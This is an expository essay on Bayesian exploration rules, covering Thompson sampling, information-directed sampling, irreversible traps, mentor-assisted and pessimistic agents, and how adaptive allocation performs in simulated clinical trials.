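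Suppose there are a hundred numbered actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. An additional action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the right action. This reward reveals θ, but the additional action is never the best choice, so Thompson sampling never takes it and makes 49.5 wrong choices on average. Information-directed sampling takes it first and then always chooses the right action, with a total regret of about 0.97.

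The rule also responds to the stakes when a safe action provides no information. Let *s* be the expected regret of the safe action and *D* that of an informative one. If the agent takes the informative action with probability *q*, the ratio is proportional to

$$\frac{\big(s+(D-s)q\big)^2}{q}.$$

If *D* is more than 2*s*, the best *q* is *s*/(*D* − *s*), which makes the expected regret for the round 2*s*. Otherwise the agent always takes the informative action. It can't always take the safe one, because the ratio is treated as infinite when there is regret but no information, a convention that *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) states explicitly.

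In the lock example, passing has an expected regret of 1 and guessing has one of about 9, so the agent guesses in about one of every eight rounds. Under the commenter's stipulation, the agent always passes, because passing loses less and provides the same information.

| Problem | Thompson sampling | Information-directed sampling | Bayes-optimal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock, 1,000 rounds | 9,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
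| Lock with the stipulation, 1,000 rounds | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lock, 10 million rounds | 4.5 million | 8 million | 4.5 million |
| Known arm with ε = 0.01, 100 other arms, 100 rounds | 50 | 2 | 1 |

These are approximate expected regrets, averaged over the prior. Information-directed sampling does much better than Thompson sampling over short periods, but worse in the lock over ten million rounds. It makes the same number of wrong guesses on average as Thompson sampling, but also passes about seven times for each guess. The rule looks only one round ahead and doesn't account for how many rounds remain.

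Russo and Van Roy prove that information-directed sampling has regret of at most √(KHT/2) over *T* rounds, where *K* is the number of actions and *H* is the initial entropy, if rewards vary by at most 1. The same bound holds for Thompson sampling. For the bandit in the table's last row, the bound is about 152, which is more than the number of rounds, so it can't explain the difference between 2 and 50. In their simulations of several standard bandits, information-directed sampling had lower regret than Thompson sampling.

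*Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) compares a discounted version of information-directed sampling with the optimal plan in problems small enough to solve numerically. One problem has a fair coin and another coin that is either better or worse, much like the walker's two paths. In that problem, the regret of information-directed sampling grows logarithmically with the horizon. The discounted version has a parameter that makes the agent greedier or more willing to explore, so the designer still has to decide how much to value information.

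Information-directed sampling loses the protection against Pascal's mugging. With a trillion dollars at stake, the expected regret is about $1,000 for refusing and about $5 for paying. Paying also tests the promise, so the agent pays. The agent also buys the shopkeeper's insurance, because the expected regret is about $3,000 without it and about $500 with it.

A cap on rewards can restore much of the protection. If no reward counts for more than $1 million, a promise with a weight of one in a billion adds at most a tenth of a cent to the expected reward, so the agent refuses to pay $5. The cap doesn't affect the shopkeeper's decision. Garrabrant's model assumes bounded rewards, so a sufficiently low bound would protect even the one-step rule. But if the agent gave the promise a weight of one in 100,000, the promise would be worth up to $10 under the $1 million cap, and the agent would pay.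 A lower cap would prevent this, but it might hide real differences between large losses.

### Why agents rarely compute the optimal plan

A Bayes-optimal planner would consider the stakes, the information and the remaining time. In the lock this is easy, because only the numbers of codes and rounds left matter. With two hypotheses, a single number describes the agent's beliefs, which is why Hirling and colleagues could compute the optimal plan.

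Most problems have far more possible states of belief. Suppose a doctor has ten unrelated treatments, and each either works or fails. After a hundred patients, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible records of successes and failures, and a complete plan needs an action for every record that could arise. Russo and Van Roy note that even storing such a plan is generally infeasible. For independent treatments and constant discounting, the Gittins index avoids this problem by evaluating each treatment separately, since one treatment can have only 5,151 records over a hundred patients. But the method fails when results from one treatment provide evidence about another, as they do in the medical example.

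*Bayes-CPACE* (2018) cites a 1987 proof by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that finding the best plan over a finite period is PSPACE-complete when the agent can't observe the full state of its environment. This means the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

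Even choosing actions whose value is always within a fixed error of the optimum is intractable in general, according to *Learning is planning* (2012). An efficient method exists in many situations if the agent may make larger errors in a limited number of rounds. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) presents a method that searches through simulated futures, starting from the agent's current beliefs, and proves that the method's choices converge to the optimal plan as the number of simulations goes to infinity.

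Information-directed sampling avoids planning many rounds ahead, but it still has to estimate the expected regret and information gain of each action, which can take a lot of computation. Kobiela and Gutmann (2026), in *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design*, do much of this computation before any data arrive, so that the agent can estimate both quantities quickly when it has to choose.

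## Mistakes that cannot be undone

In the earlier examples, a walker who met wolves lost one day's trip and could try again the next day. Suppose now that the wolves kill the walker. The known path still succeeds half the time. The new path succeeds 80% of the time if there are no wolves and is fatal if there are. In this example, there are wolves on the new path.

Let *q* be the weight of the wolves hypothesis. Each morning, a walker using Thompson sampling draws it with probability *q* and takes the known path, and otherwise takes the new path and dies. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about the known path, so a walker who is still alive has learned nothing and *q* has not changed. Therefore

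$$P(\text{alive after } n \text{ days}) = q^n.$$

| Weight of the truth | Alive after 1 day | Alive after 100 days | Alive after 10,000 days | Average day of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 37% | almost 0 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% | 10,000 |

With a low prior on the truth, the walker almost certainly dies on the first day. A high prior only delays the death. To have a 99% chance of surviving 30,000 days, about a human lifetime, the walker must give the false hypothesis a weight of at most about one in three million. Drawing a hypothesis once a month instead of once a day makes the walker live about thirty times as long, but the number of draws still grows without limit, so the walker dies with probability one.

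The result would be different if the safe path gave the walker evidence about the wolves. Suppose sheep graze beside the known path on half of all mornings if there are no wolves, and never if there are. Each trip without sheep then doubles the odds on the wolves hypothesis, and the risk of a fatal draw shrinks quickly. If there are wolves, a walker who starts with a weight of 0.9 on that hypothesis survives forever with probability 0.81, and one who starts with 0.5 survives with probability 0.21.

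### What a planner does

For a Bayes-optimal planner in the version without sheep, trying the new path is worth 0.8 successful trips per remaining day if there are no wolves, and nothing if there are. The known path is worth 0.5 per day either way. One trip settles the question, so the planner tries the new path if

$$0.8(1-q) > 0.5,$$

which means *q* below 0.375, however many days remain. If *q* is higher, the planner never takes the new path and never meets the wolves. A walker using Thompson sampling with *q* = 0.5 has an even chance of dying on the first day.

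If *q* is below 0.375, though, the planner takes the new path at once and certainly dies, while Thompson sampling would have given the walker a probability *q* of surviving that day. The new path is still a good bet by the planner's own beliefs. Suppose a thousand planners in different valleys give wolves a weight of 0.3, and wolves live in 30% of those valleys. About 300 planners die on the first day, but the average over all thousand rises from 0.5 to 0.56 successful trips per day. This calculation counts death only as the loss of the remaining trips. Anyone who thinks death is worse than that has to include it in the rewards.

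The planner can also be too cautious. If there are no wolves but it gives them a weight of 0.4, it loses 0.3 trips a day forever and never finds out. Leike and colleagues cite a more extreme result, that a sufficiently bad prior can make a Bayesian agent follow any policy that yields some reward. This could happen if the agent gives enough weight to the hypothesis that any departure from its routine is fatal. It would then stick to the routine, which provides no evidence against that hypothesis.

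### Why the convergence theorems do not help

An agent in a trap counts as asymptotically optimal, and death is such a trap. In the wolves example, the walker meets the definition only by dying. With a discount factor of 0.9 and *q* = 0.99, a living walker could attain a value of 0.5 by always taking the known path, but Thompson sampling yields only 0.454. This shortfall of 0.046 is the same every day the walker is alive. The expected shortfall goes to zero, as the 2016 theorem requires, only because the walker is less and less likely to be alive.

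The proof for a finite list doesn't apply to mistakes that cannot be undone, because it assumes that a choice in one round doesn't change the options in later rounds. The regret theorem excludes such mistakes by assuming recoverability, which means that an agent can eventually make up for past mistakes. Leike and colleagues call this assumption unavoidable.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of why some such assumption is necessary. An agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a second state and earns 0 forever. In another environment, *a* and *b* are swapped. Whatever rule the agent uses, it takes *a* first with some probability *p*. Over *T* rounds, its expected regret is then at least about (1 − *p*)*T* in the first environment and *pT* in the second. These add up to *T*, so in one of the two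 environments the agent loses, on average, at least about half of the available reward. Choosing the first action by a fair coin toss gives the smallest worst-case regret.

The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* presents the same pair as a choice between Heaven and Hell, and uses it to define which lists of hypotheses are learnable. A list is learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount factor, has regret per round that goes to zero under every hypothesis as the discount factor approaches one. In that limit the agent's effective horizon grows, so the reward lost to a short period of exploration becomes a vanishing share of the total. All lists of bandits are learnable, as are lists of environments with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. The Heaven and Hell pair is not learnable,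 because the first action permanently determines where the agent ends up.

Whether a choice counts as a trap in this sense depends on how the agent divides up its uncertainty. If a fair coin inside the environment decides which action leads to Heaven, there is only one hypothesis. Someone who knew it would still have to guess, so neither action causes regret. The agent's chance of ending up in Hell is one half either way.

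### Curiosity that kills

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* shows that in many environments, asymptotic optimality leaves an agent no room to be cautious about traps, even though it is a weaker goal than low regret. It only requires the agent to act as well as possible from wherever it is.

The main theorem concerns an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. It assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Rewards may still reach the maximum infinitely often, as long as they don't stay near it for most of the agent's effective horizon. Under these assumptions, with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

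An event such as the agent's destruction is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which some fixed series of actions has at least a fixed chance ε of causing it. If such opportunities keep coming, the agent is eventually destroyed. If they stop, the paper calls the agent incapacitated, on the grounds that a person or an autopilot that can no longer do anything fatal has lost most of its abilities. The paper concedes that the word would not fit a chess program that could never destroy itself in the first place.

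The proof relies on overly optimistic hypotheses. Suppose the agent has jumped off a cliff nine times and survived. Consider an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth jump and then gives the maximum reward forever. It is computable, and no observation can rule it out before the tenth jump. An agent that never jumped again would forever fall short of the best value in that environment. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment must therefore jump a tenth time, and by the same argument an eleventh. In general, it tries every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each jump has a one in a thousand chance of killing the agent, it survives a thousand jumps with probability 0.37 and ten thousand with probability 0.00005.

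One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent can't leave such a possibility untested.

A second theorem covers weakly optimal agents when dangers are within reach in a fixed share of all rounds. The paper counts Thompson sampling among these agents. The 2016 theorem is about optimality in mean instead, but this probably doesn't change the conclusion, because an agent's expected shortfall can't go to zero if it keeps passing up what would be perfect rewards in a fixed share of rounds. Thompson sampling also jumps for a more direct reason. The hypothesis that the tenth jump leads to heaven makes the same predictions as the truth until that jump, so it keeps its weight relative to the truth, and the agent eventually draws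 it.

A Bayes-optimal planner can escape irreversible mistakes because it may stop testing for good. The paper gives an example with a discount factor of 0.9, where a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2 and another action gives 0 at first but might give 1 from some unknown date onwards. Half the prior weight is on the hypothesis that the second action never gives a reward. At the start, testing that action once and switching to the safe one if the test fails has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never testing. After a failed test in round 100, the hypotheses with later dates have a combined weight of only 1/103, and another test is worth at most 0.455. The planner therefore stops testing, which protects it if further tests are dangerous.

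### Assuming that mistakes can be repaired

The most common response is to assume that the environment has no traps. This does no harm when it is true, as it is for a website that shows a reader the wrong article, but the loss can be total when it is false. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* contrasts this with the common assumption that noise is normally distributed, which is also often wrong but usually makes an algorithm perform only slightly worse.

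Researchers also often divide time into episodes. In some versions, the environment resets after each episode, so no mistake lasts. In others, they measure the agent's regret in each episode only against someone who starts that episode from the same position. An agent that has fallen into a trap then has no further regret, because the comparison starts in the trap too. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for a spacecraft or in surgery, unless the simulation is good enough to train the algorithm completely.

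Whether a loss is recoverable can also depend on whose loss it is. A fatal drug kills the patient, but a doctor who treats each patient as a separate round can recover from the mistake, because the bandit model counts the death as a single failure and the next round begins with a new patient.

### Asking someone who knows the traps

Kosoy's remedy is delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can either act itself or let an adviser choose the action. When it delegates, the agent sees both the adviser's choice and the result. Each hypothesis describes the adviser as well as the environment. Under every hypothesis, the adviser must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε.

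The algorithm is a modified form of Thompson sampling:

1. Draw a hypothesis and follow its best policy for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, check whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take it. If so, delegate instead.
3. Update the weights on everything observed, including the adviser's choices.
4. Discard any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η.

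If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis before its period ends, it takes any action that is safe under all the remaining hypotheses. If there is no such action, it delegates.

Suppose the walker has such an adviser, starts with equal weights, and uses a threshold of 0.01. The adviser never takes the new path if there are wolves, and takes it one time in ten if there are none. A walker who draws the no-wolves hypothesis wants to take the new path, but the other hypothesis implies that the adviser never would, so the walker delegates. Each time the adviser takes the known path, the odds on wolves rise by a factor of 1/0.9. After 44 such delegations, the no-wolves hypothesis falls below the threshold. The walker discards it, takes the known path from then on, and never dies.

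If there are no wolves, the adviser takes the new path after about ten delegations on average, which immediately refutes the wolves hypothesis. But there is about a 1% chance that the adviser avoids the new path 44 times in a row, and the walker would then discard the true hypothesis and stay on the known path for good. Any threshold carries some risk of this kind, and with other numbers the mistake could lead into a trap. For *N* hypotheses with equal prior weights, the probability of ever discarding the truth is at most η(*N* − 1). Without the threshold, however, the walker would keep delegating now and then, because the weight of the no-wolves hypothesis would never reach zero.

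Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than the 3/4 power of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and that the number of delegations grows no faster than its 1/4 power. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 rounds gives a regret of about 1,000 with 10 delegations, and a horizon of 100 million rounds gives a regret of about a million with 100 delegations. Always delegating would not guarantee such low regret. In a bandit, every action is safe in the long run, so an adviser who picks arms at random meets both conditions, and an agent that always delegated to this adviser would lose a constant amount per round.

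The bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. Suppose there are two actions, the adviser takes an optimal one at least 10% of the time, and the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The bound is then below total loss only if the horizon is longer than about 530 rounds with two hypotheses, or about 28 million with ten. The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular horizon.

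The condition on the adviser is the hardest to meet in practice. The adviser must avoid every trap and, in every state, must take the best action at least some of the time.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* proposes another agent, Mentee, that requires less of its adviser, a mentor who can be far from optimal. Mentee usually takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward under its beliefs. It explores only by deferring to the mentor, and is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more. If the effective horizon is bounded and the mentor's policy is on Mentee's list, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. But Mentee's own choices depend on its prior, so if it gave the wolves too little weight, it could take the new path before learning anything from the mentor.

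A mentor could instead watch the agent and step in when it is about to do something dangerous. This interferes less with an agent that is already doing well. But a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger when the agent starts one.

### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the random draw with a worst case. Their agent goes through its hypotheses from the most probable down until they cover more than a fraction β of the total weight. It then follows the policy whose value is highest under whichever of these hypotheses is worst for it:

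$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in M_\beta} V_\nu(\pi),$$

where M_β is the set of hypotheses it has kept. With β = 0.95, the walker avoids the new path if the wolves hypothesis has a weight of at least 0.05. The planner needed 0.375. The pessimist's threshold would stay the same even if the new path were a hundred times better without wolves, because the worst case would still be death.

With a weight of 0.01 on the wolves hypothesis, the walker would ignore it and die. But the designer can choose β to prevent this. As shown earlier, the probability that the truth's weight ever falls to a fraction *d* of its prior is at most *d*. A hypothesis with a weight of at least 1 − β is always in the set. So if the truth has a prior of 0.01, setting β to 0.9995 keeps it in the set forever with probability at least 95%. The drawback is that the set also includes every other hypothesis with a weight of at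 least 0.0005, even far-fetched ones that treat harmless actions as fatal.

A very pessimistic agent therefore explores little by itself. Cohen and Hutter also give it a mentor, and use Thompson sampling to determine when it defers to the mentor. The agent draws one hypothesis about the environment and another about the mentor's policy, and calculates the value of the mentor's policy if both are true. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero. Suppose the walker draws the hypotheses that there are no wolves and that the mentor always takes the new path. The mentor's policy then has a value of 0.8, and the walker's worst-case value is 0.5. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the walker defers with probability 0.15. The draw affects only whether the walker defers, so drawing a false hypothesis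 can't by itself send the walker up the new path.

If the mentor then takes the known path, the walker learns that asking is less useful than it seemed. The walker does not treat the mentor's choice as evidence of wolves, because it keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the environment. In Kosoy's version, if the adviser avoids the new path, that is evidence of danger.

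Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor for help goes to zero. They also prove that the designer can choose the list of hypotheses to guard against any class of events up to a given complexity. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will then probably never cause a given event in the class unless the mentor has already caused it. The designer doesn't have to know how to describe the event.

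Such a guarantee is possible because we can give the true hypothesis a twin that makes the same predictions until the event first happens and predicts no reward afterwards. Until then, observations can't distinguish the two, so the twin's weight relative to the truth doesn't change. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the set, so causing the event looks worthless in the worst case. The proof about curiosity used the opposite kind of twin, one that predicts heaven after the next attempt.

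The guarantees require both the true environment and the mentor's policy to be on the agent's lists, and the rewards it actually receives to stay above some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter say the drawback is intractability, since the agent has to compute weights and worst cases over a very large list. The agent also relies on its mentor to show it new things worth doing. They cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism, always planning for the worst possible outcome, did more harm than good.

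### A prior that already marks the dangers

Most people avoid poison without having tried it, because somebody warned them. A designer can warn an agent in a similar way by giving a high prior to the hypotheses that describe the real dangers. For a planner, this works well even if the prior is rough. In the wolves example, any prior above 0.375 is enough.

Thompson sampling needs near certainty, because it keeps testing the warning as long as the false hypothesis has any weight. Discarding unlikely hypotheses, as Kosoy's algorithm does, would fix this. A walker who gives the wolf hypothesis a weight of 0.9999 and drops every hypothesis below 0.001 never takes the new path. But if the hypothesis describing a real danger or a real improvement starts below 0.001, the walker drops it too, and then has no protection against that danger or no way to find that improvement.

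The prior also has to include the agent's actual environment. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a planner whose actions have no effect on what it observes, although it does not know this. It keeps observing Morse code messages that promise a long reward if, until some later date, it takes an action that lowers its immediate reward. Each promise turns out to be false, and a new one follows. For each promise, the prior includes a hypothesis under which that promise is true, but it does not include the actual environment, where they are all false. Under some priors, the planner obeys the messages for a fixed share of its expected lifetime, even though none of its hypotheses contains a trap.

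### Are long-run guarantees worth having?

It may seem pointless to ask for guarantees that hold under every hypothesis if the designer has to supply a good prior anyway. Any list of hypotheses broad enough for the real world will contain pairs like Heaven and Hell, so no rule can satisfy such a guarantee, and a rule that comes close in the long run may do so by trying everything. Suppose a town gives a weight of 0.05 to the hypothesis that releasing a foreign fish into its lake would help the fishery, and 0.95 to the hypothesis that this would ruin it for good. If the town draws a hypothesis once a year and acts on it, it is more likely than not to release the fish within 14 years. On this view, the town should choose the best prior it can, plan with that prior, and give up on asymptotic optimality.

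The opposing view is that a guarantee holding only on average under the prior depends too much on luck. A planner whose prior is slightly too fearful may never test anything. The first people to experiment with electricity could not have proved it was harmless, but experimenting was still a good idea. An account of rational action should explain why such optimism tends to succeed, which a prior chosen by hand does not do.

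Part of the disagreement comes from using two different meanings of "long run". Asymptotic optimality keeps the agent's discounting fixed as time passes, so it ignores all earlier losses, including the agent's death. The learnability condition, like Kosoy's regret bound, counts every loss from the first round and lets the horizon grow, so an agent that dies on the first day fails it completely. The remaining dispute is about whether the real world is learnable, in the sense that agents can discover each trap before they reach it. Some dangers give warning signs, but others may become known only through the first accident.

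The same essay proves that if some rule can learn a countable list of hypotheses, Bayes-optimal planning learns it too as the discount factor approaches one, for any prior that gives every hypothesis some weight. This is compatible with Orseau's result that planners eventually stop testing, because that result assumes fixed discounting.

Thompson sampling does not have this property when some actions are fatal. The valley with the sheep is learnable because the walker can stay on the known path for twenty days and conclude that there are wolves if no sheep appear. A planner with enough days ahead does this even if it thinks wolves are unlikely. A walker using Thompson sampling with equal weights takes the new path on the first morning with probability one half, no matter how many days it could lose.

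## Simulations and clinical trials

Researchers can use simulations to measure how much an agent loses in its first few hundred decisions, which the convergence proofs do not show. They choose which hypothesis is true, run each decision rule thousands of times and add up the losses. The most disputed practical case is the one Thompson had in mind, where doctors must choose a treatment for each patient while still learning which one works.

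### When early rewards count most

Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, simulated an agent that discounts future rewards. Each day the agent rents any selection from four tools. A tool is worth about 15 on days when it is useful and about 1 on other days. The agent earns the value of the best tool it rented, minus a rent of 2 or 3 for each tool, and sees only how the tools it rented did.

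In the first of two models, exactly one of four tools is useful each day. Two tools are good, each with a 40% chance of being the useful one, and the other two each have a 10% chance. The agent has six hypotheses about which pair is good. In the second model, each tool is good or bad independently of the others, which makes 16 hypotheses, and the agent can learn about a tool only by renting it. Francetich and Kreps ran each rule 10,000 times for every combination of model, rent and discount factor (0.9, 0.96 or 0.99), twelve cases in all.

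| Rule | What the agent rents | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| One-step Bayesian | The set with the highest expected reward today | Very well in the first model with a rent of 2, less well elsewhere |
| One-step with extra tests | The same, except that on day *t* it rents all four tools with probability 1/*t* | Worse than the plain one-step rule in all twelve cases |
| Thompson sampling | The best set under a randomly drawn hypothesis | Usually found the best set, but earned little early on |
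| Optimistic | The best set under the most favourable hypothesis whose weight exceeds a threshold | Similar to Thompson sampling, but generally faster |
| Cautiously optimistic | Of the sets that are best under some hypothesis above the threshold, the one with the highest expected reward today | Better than Thompson sampling in all twelve cases |
| One-step look-ahead | The best set for today if the agent had to choose one set tomorrow and keep it for good | First or second in all twelve cases |

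A rough calculation for the first model shows why Thompson sampling starts poorly. With a rent of 2, the right pair earns about 8.3 a day, a pair with one good tool about 4.2, and a pair with none about zero. If the six hypotheses were equally likely, the agent would earn about 4.2 on average on the first day. Renting all four tools earns about 7.2 and also reveals which one was useful. The agent never rents all four under Thompson sampling, because that is not the best choice under any hypothesis.

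The one-step rule rents all four tools under about 90% of the beliefs the agent could hold in that case, so it learns as a side effect. At a discount factor of 0.99, it earned 8.13 a day on average, the same as the look-ahead rule. With a rent of 3, the full set earns only about 3.2, so the one-step rule tends to rent fewer tools and learns less. At that rent, it earned 5.76 a day, compared with 6.01 for the look-ahead rule.

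A poor start matters more when the discount factor is lower. The first ten days carry 65% of the total weight at 0.9, but only 10% at 0.99. Thompson sampling's results were moderate or poor at 0.9 and 0.96. They were generally better at 0.99, but still mediocre in the second model with a rent of 3.

The rules that earned the most were often not the ones that found the best set. In the second model, Thompson sampling had usually found the best set by day 450. The look-ahead rule earned more, but with a rent of 2 and three good tools it had found the best set in only 46% of runs. The one-step rule with extra tests is certain to find the best set eventually, but by day 450 it had not done so in about 38% of runs with a rent of 2 and 51% with a rent of 3.

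Francetich and Kreps also prove that in problems like these, where the list of hypotheses is finite and includes the true one, Thompson sampling's average reward converges to the best possible with probability one. Leike and colleagues had left the same question open for more general environments.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Thompson sampling, because Francetich and Kreps first tuned the thresholds of the two optimistic rules on the same problems, and Thompson sampling has nothing to tune. It also doesn't test bad priors, since they drew the true hypothesis from the agent's own prior in every run. They warn that the Bayesian rules could be disastrous with a badly wrong prior. A cruder rule, which rents everything for a few days and then keeps whichever set would have earned the most, might then be safer.

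### How often a trial favours the worse treatment

In an ordinary trial of two treatments, doctors give each one to about half of the patients throughout. With Thompson sampling, each treatment's share matches its current probability of being better. The essay *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, by a designer of such trials, defends this on ethical grounds. Many patients join a trial believing it is meant to help them, and this allocation makes them more likely to get the better treatment.

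*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) adds that technology companies use Thompson sampling where only advertising revenue is at stake, and that the case for using it in medicine should therefore be at least as strong. But a trial also has to produce evidence that convinces doctors elsewhere, and it has far fewer patients than a large website has visitors.

*Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Thall, Fox and Wathen, 2014) simulated trials with up to 200 patients, in which one treatment succeeded in 25% of patients and the other in 35%. Each trial stopped as soon as one treatment had a more than 99% probability of being better. On average, Thompson sampling gave the better treatment to 66 more patients than the worse one. But in 13.8% of trials, the worse treatment went to over 20 more patients than the better one, and in 2.5% of trials it went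 to at least 164 more. Early bad luck caused these imbalances, as in the wolves example.

On average, Thompson sampling was still better for the patients in the trial, with about 48 getting the worse treatment, compared with 67 under equal allocation with the same stopping rule. It was worse for future patients, because only 30% of the trials using it correctly concluded which treatment was better, compared with 46% under equal allocation. Thall and colleagues presented their objections to cancer specialists the following year, in *Statistical controversies in clinical research* (2015).

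A few simulated trials can easily miss this risk. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* illustrates Thompson sampling with eight simulated trials, at success rates of 30% and 45%, and describes a drift towards the better treatment. If one trial in ten went badly wrong, a set of eight would include no such trial 43% of the time.

### What to compare it with

Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) answered in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that the risk depends on the version of the rule and what it is compared with. They simulated trials of 200 patients with the same success rates and no early stopping.

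| Allocation | Extra patients on the better treatment (average) | Middle 95% of trials | Chance of over 20 extra on the worse | Average successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 95 | −182 to 190 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Coin toss for each patient | 0 | −28 to 28 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Equal numbers in every block | 0 | 0 | 0% | 60 |
| Randomised play-the-winner | 14 | −16 to 44 | 1.1% | 61 |
| Square-root target | 17 | −10 to 46 | 0.3% | 61 |
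| Better treatment for everyone | 200 | 200 | 0% | 70 |

In play-the-winner, doctors draw a ball from an urn to choose each patient's treatment. After a success they add a ball for the same treatment, and after a failure they add one for the other. The square-root target minimises expected failures for a chosen level of precision by making each treatment's share of patients proportional to the square root of its success rate. If the success rates are 25% and 35%, the better treatment gets 54% of patients.

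Robertson and colleagues consider the coin toss a fairer comparison than the perfectly balanced blocks. It too produces an imbalance of over 20 patients fairly often, but it rarely gives the worse treatment more than 28 extra patients, while Thompson sampling gives it at least 182 extra in one trial in forty. Compared with equal allocation, Thompson sampling gains five successes on average, but in those worst trials the expected loss is nine or more.

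The risk is smaller in larger trials and when the treatments differ more. With 654 patients, the chance that the worse treatment gets more patients than the better one, by over a tenth of the trial's total, falls to 4.2%. With 200 patients, Thompson sampling is less likely than assignment by coin toss to produce a large imbalance toward the worse treatment once the better one succeeds in more than about 40% of patients. Imbalances between nearly equal treatments do little harm, as *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) also points out. The risk of up to 43% that Robertson and colleagues also quote from the earlier work comes from Thall and colleagues' 2014 simulations of two equally good treatments, so no patient got a worse one.

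Some adaptive rules are therefore much safer than Thompson sampling. But play-the-winner and the square-root target are safer because they shift few patients toward the treatment that seems better, and they gain only about one extra success in 200 patients. The two research groups measured almost exactly the same risk for Thompson sampling itself.

Estimates of statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a real difference, differ in a similar way. With 200 patients and success rates of 25% and 35%, giving 20 patients the worse treatment and 180 the better one makes the standard error of the difference about 60% larger than an even split does. A moderate shift reduces power much less. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* simulated trials of 116 patients in which a version of Thompson sampling assigned 73% of patients to the better treatment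 and had a power of 87%, compared with 90% under equal allocation. The difference between the treatments was large, about half a standard deviation. The shares also varied so little between runs that the simulations probably used a damped version.

An older dispute also depended on which version of the rule was used. In 2011, Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin simulated a heavily damped version, with allocation shares capped at 80%, and concluded that adaptive allocation offered trial patients modest benefit or none. Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues have published a reply, in *A historical note* (2026), that three of them wrote at the time.

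### Safeguards and what they cost

Trial designers usually begin with a period of equal allocation, dampen the probabilities, or guarantee each treatment a minimum share of patients. To dampen the probabilities, they raise each treatment's probability of being best to a power *c* between 0 and 1, then rescale the results to sum to one. If one treatment is 90% likely to be better and *c* is 1/2, 75% of patients receive it. In another version, *c* rises steadily from 0 to 1/2 during the trial, so a treatment that is 90% likely to be better would go to 63% of patients halfway through and 75% at the end.

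Thall and colleagues measured the effect of damping, with and without an initial 20 patients allocated equally, at success rates of 25% and 35%.

| Allocation | Average extra patients on the better treatment | Chance of over 20 extra on the worse | The same chance with an equal start | Chance of finding the better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 66 | 13.8% | 8.4% | 30% |
| Damped, *c* = 1/2 | 37 | 6.9% | 5.0% | 41% |
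| Damped, *c* rising to 1/2 | 21 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 44% |
| Equal throughout | 0 | 0% | 0% | 46% |

The second and last columns are for trials without the equal start. The equal start had almost no effect on power. The strongest damping removes most of the risk, but also about two thirds of the shift towards the better treatment. Thall and colleagues conclude that comparative trials should usually keep fixed probabilities and check the results at a few planned points.

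A minimum share of 10% ensures that the doctors keep testing a treatment that started badly. In a trial of 200 patients, the better treatment would get at least about 20, instead of the nine it gets in an unlucky run of Thompson sampling. But like any fixed rate of exploration, the minimum also keeps assigning patients to the worse treatment, which at these success rates loses one success per hundred patients. Wathen and Thall (2017) simulated trials with five treatments and found that several common adaptive rules were much less likely than equal allocation to select a superior treatment. A version with desirable properties started with equal allocation and kept each treatment's share between 10% and 90%, but it was also less likely than equal allocation to select the right treatment.

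Adaptive allocation can do better when a trial tests several treatments and only one of them works. Robertson and colleagues cite two simulation studies of this case in which it had more power than designs that allocate patients equally and drop poor treatments at planned checks. Moving patients away from treatments that don't work leaves more for comparing the one that does with the standard treatment, provided the standard treatment also keeps enough patients.

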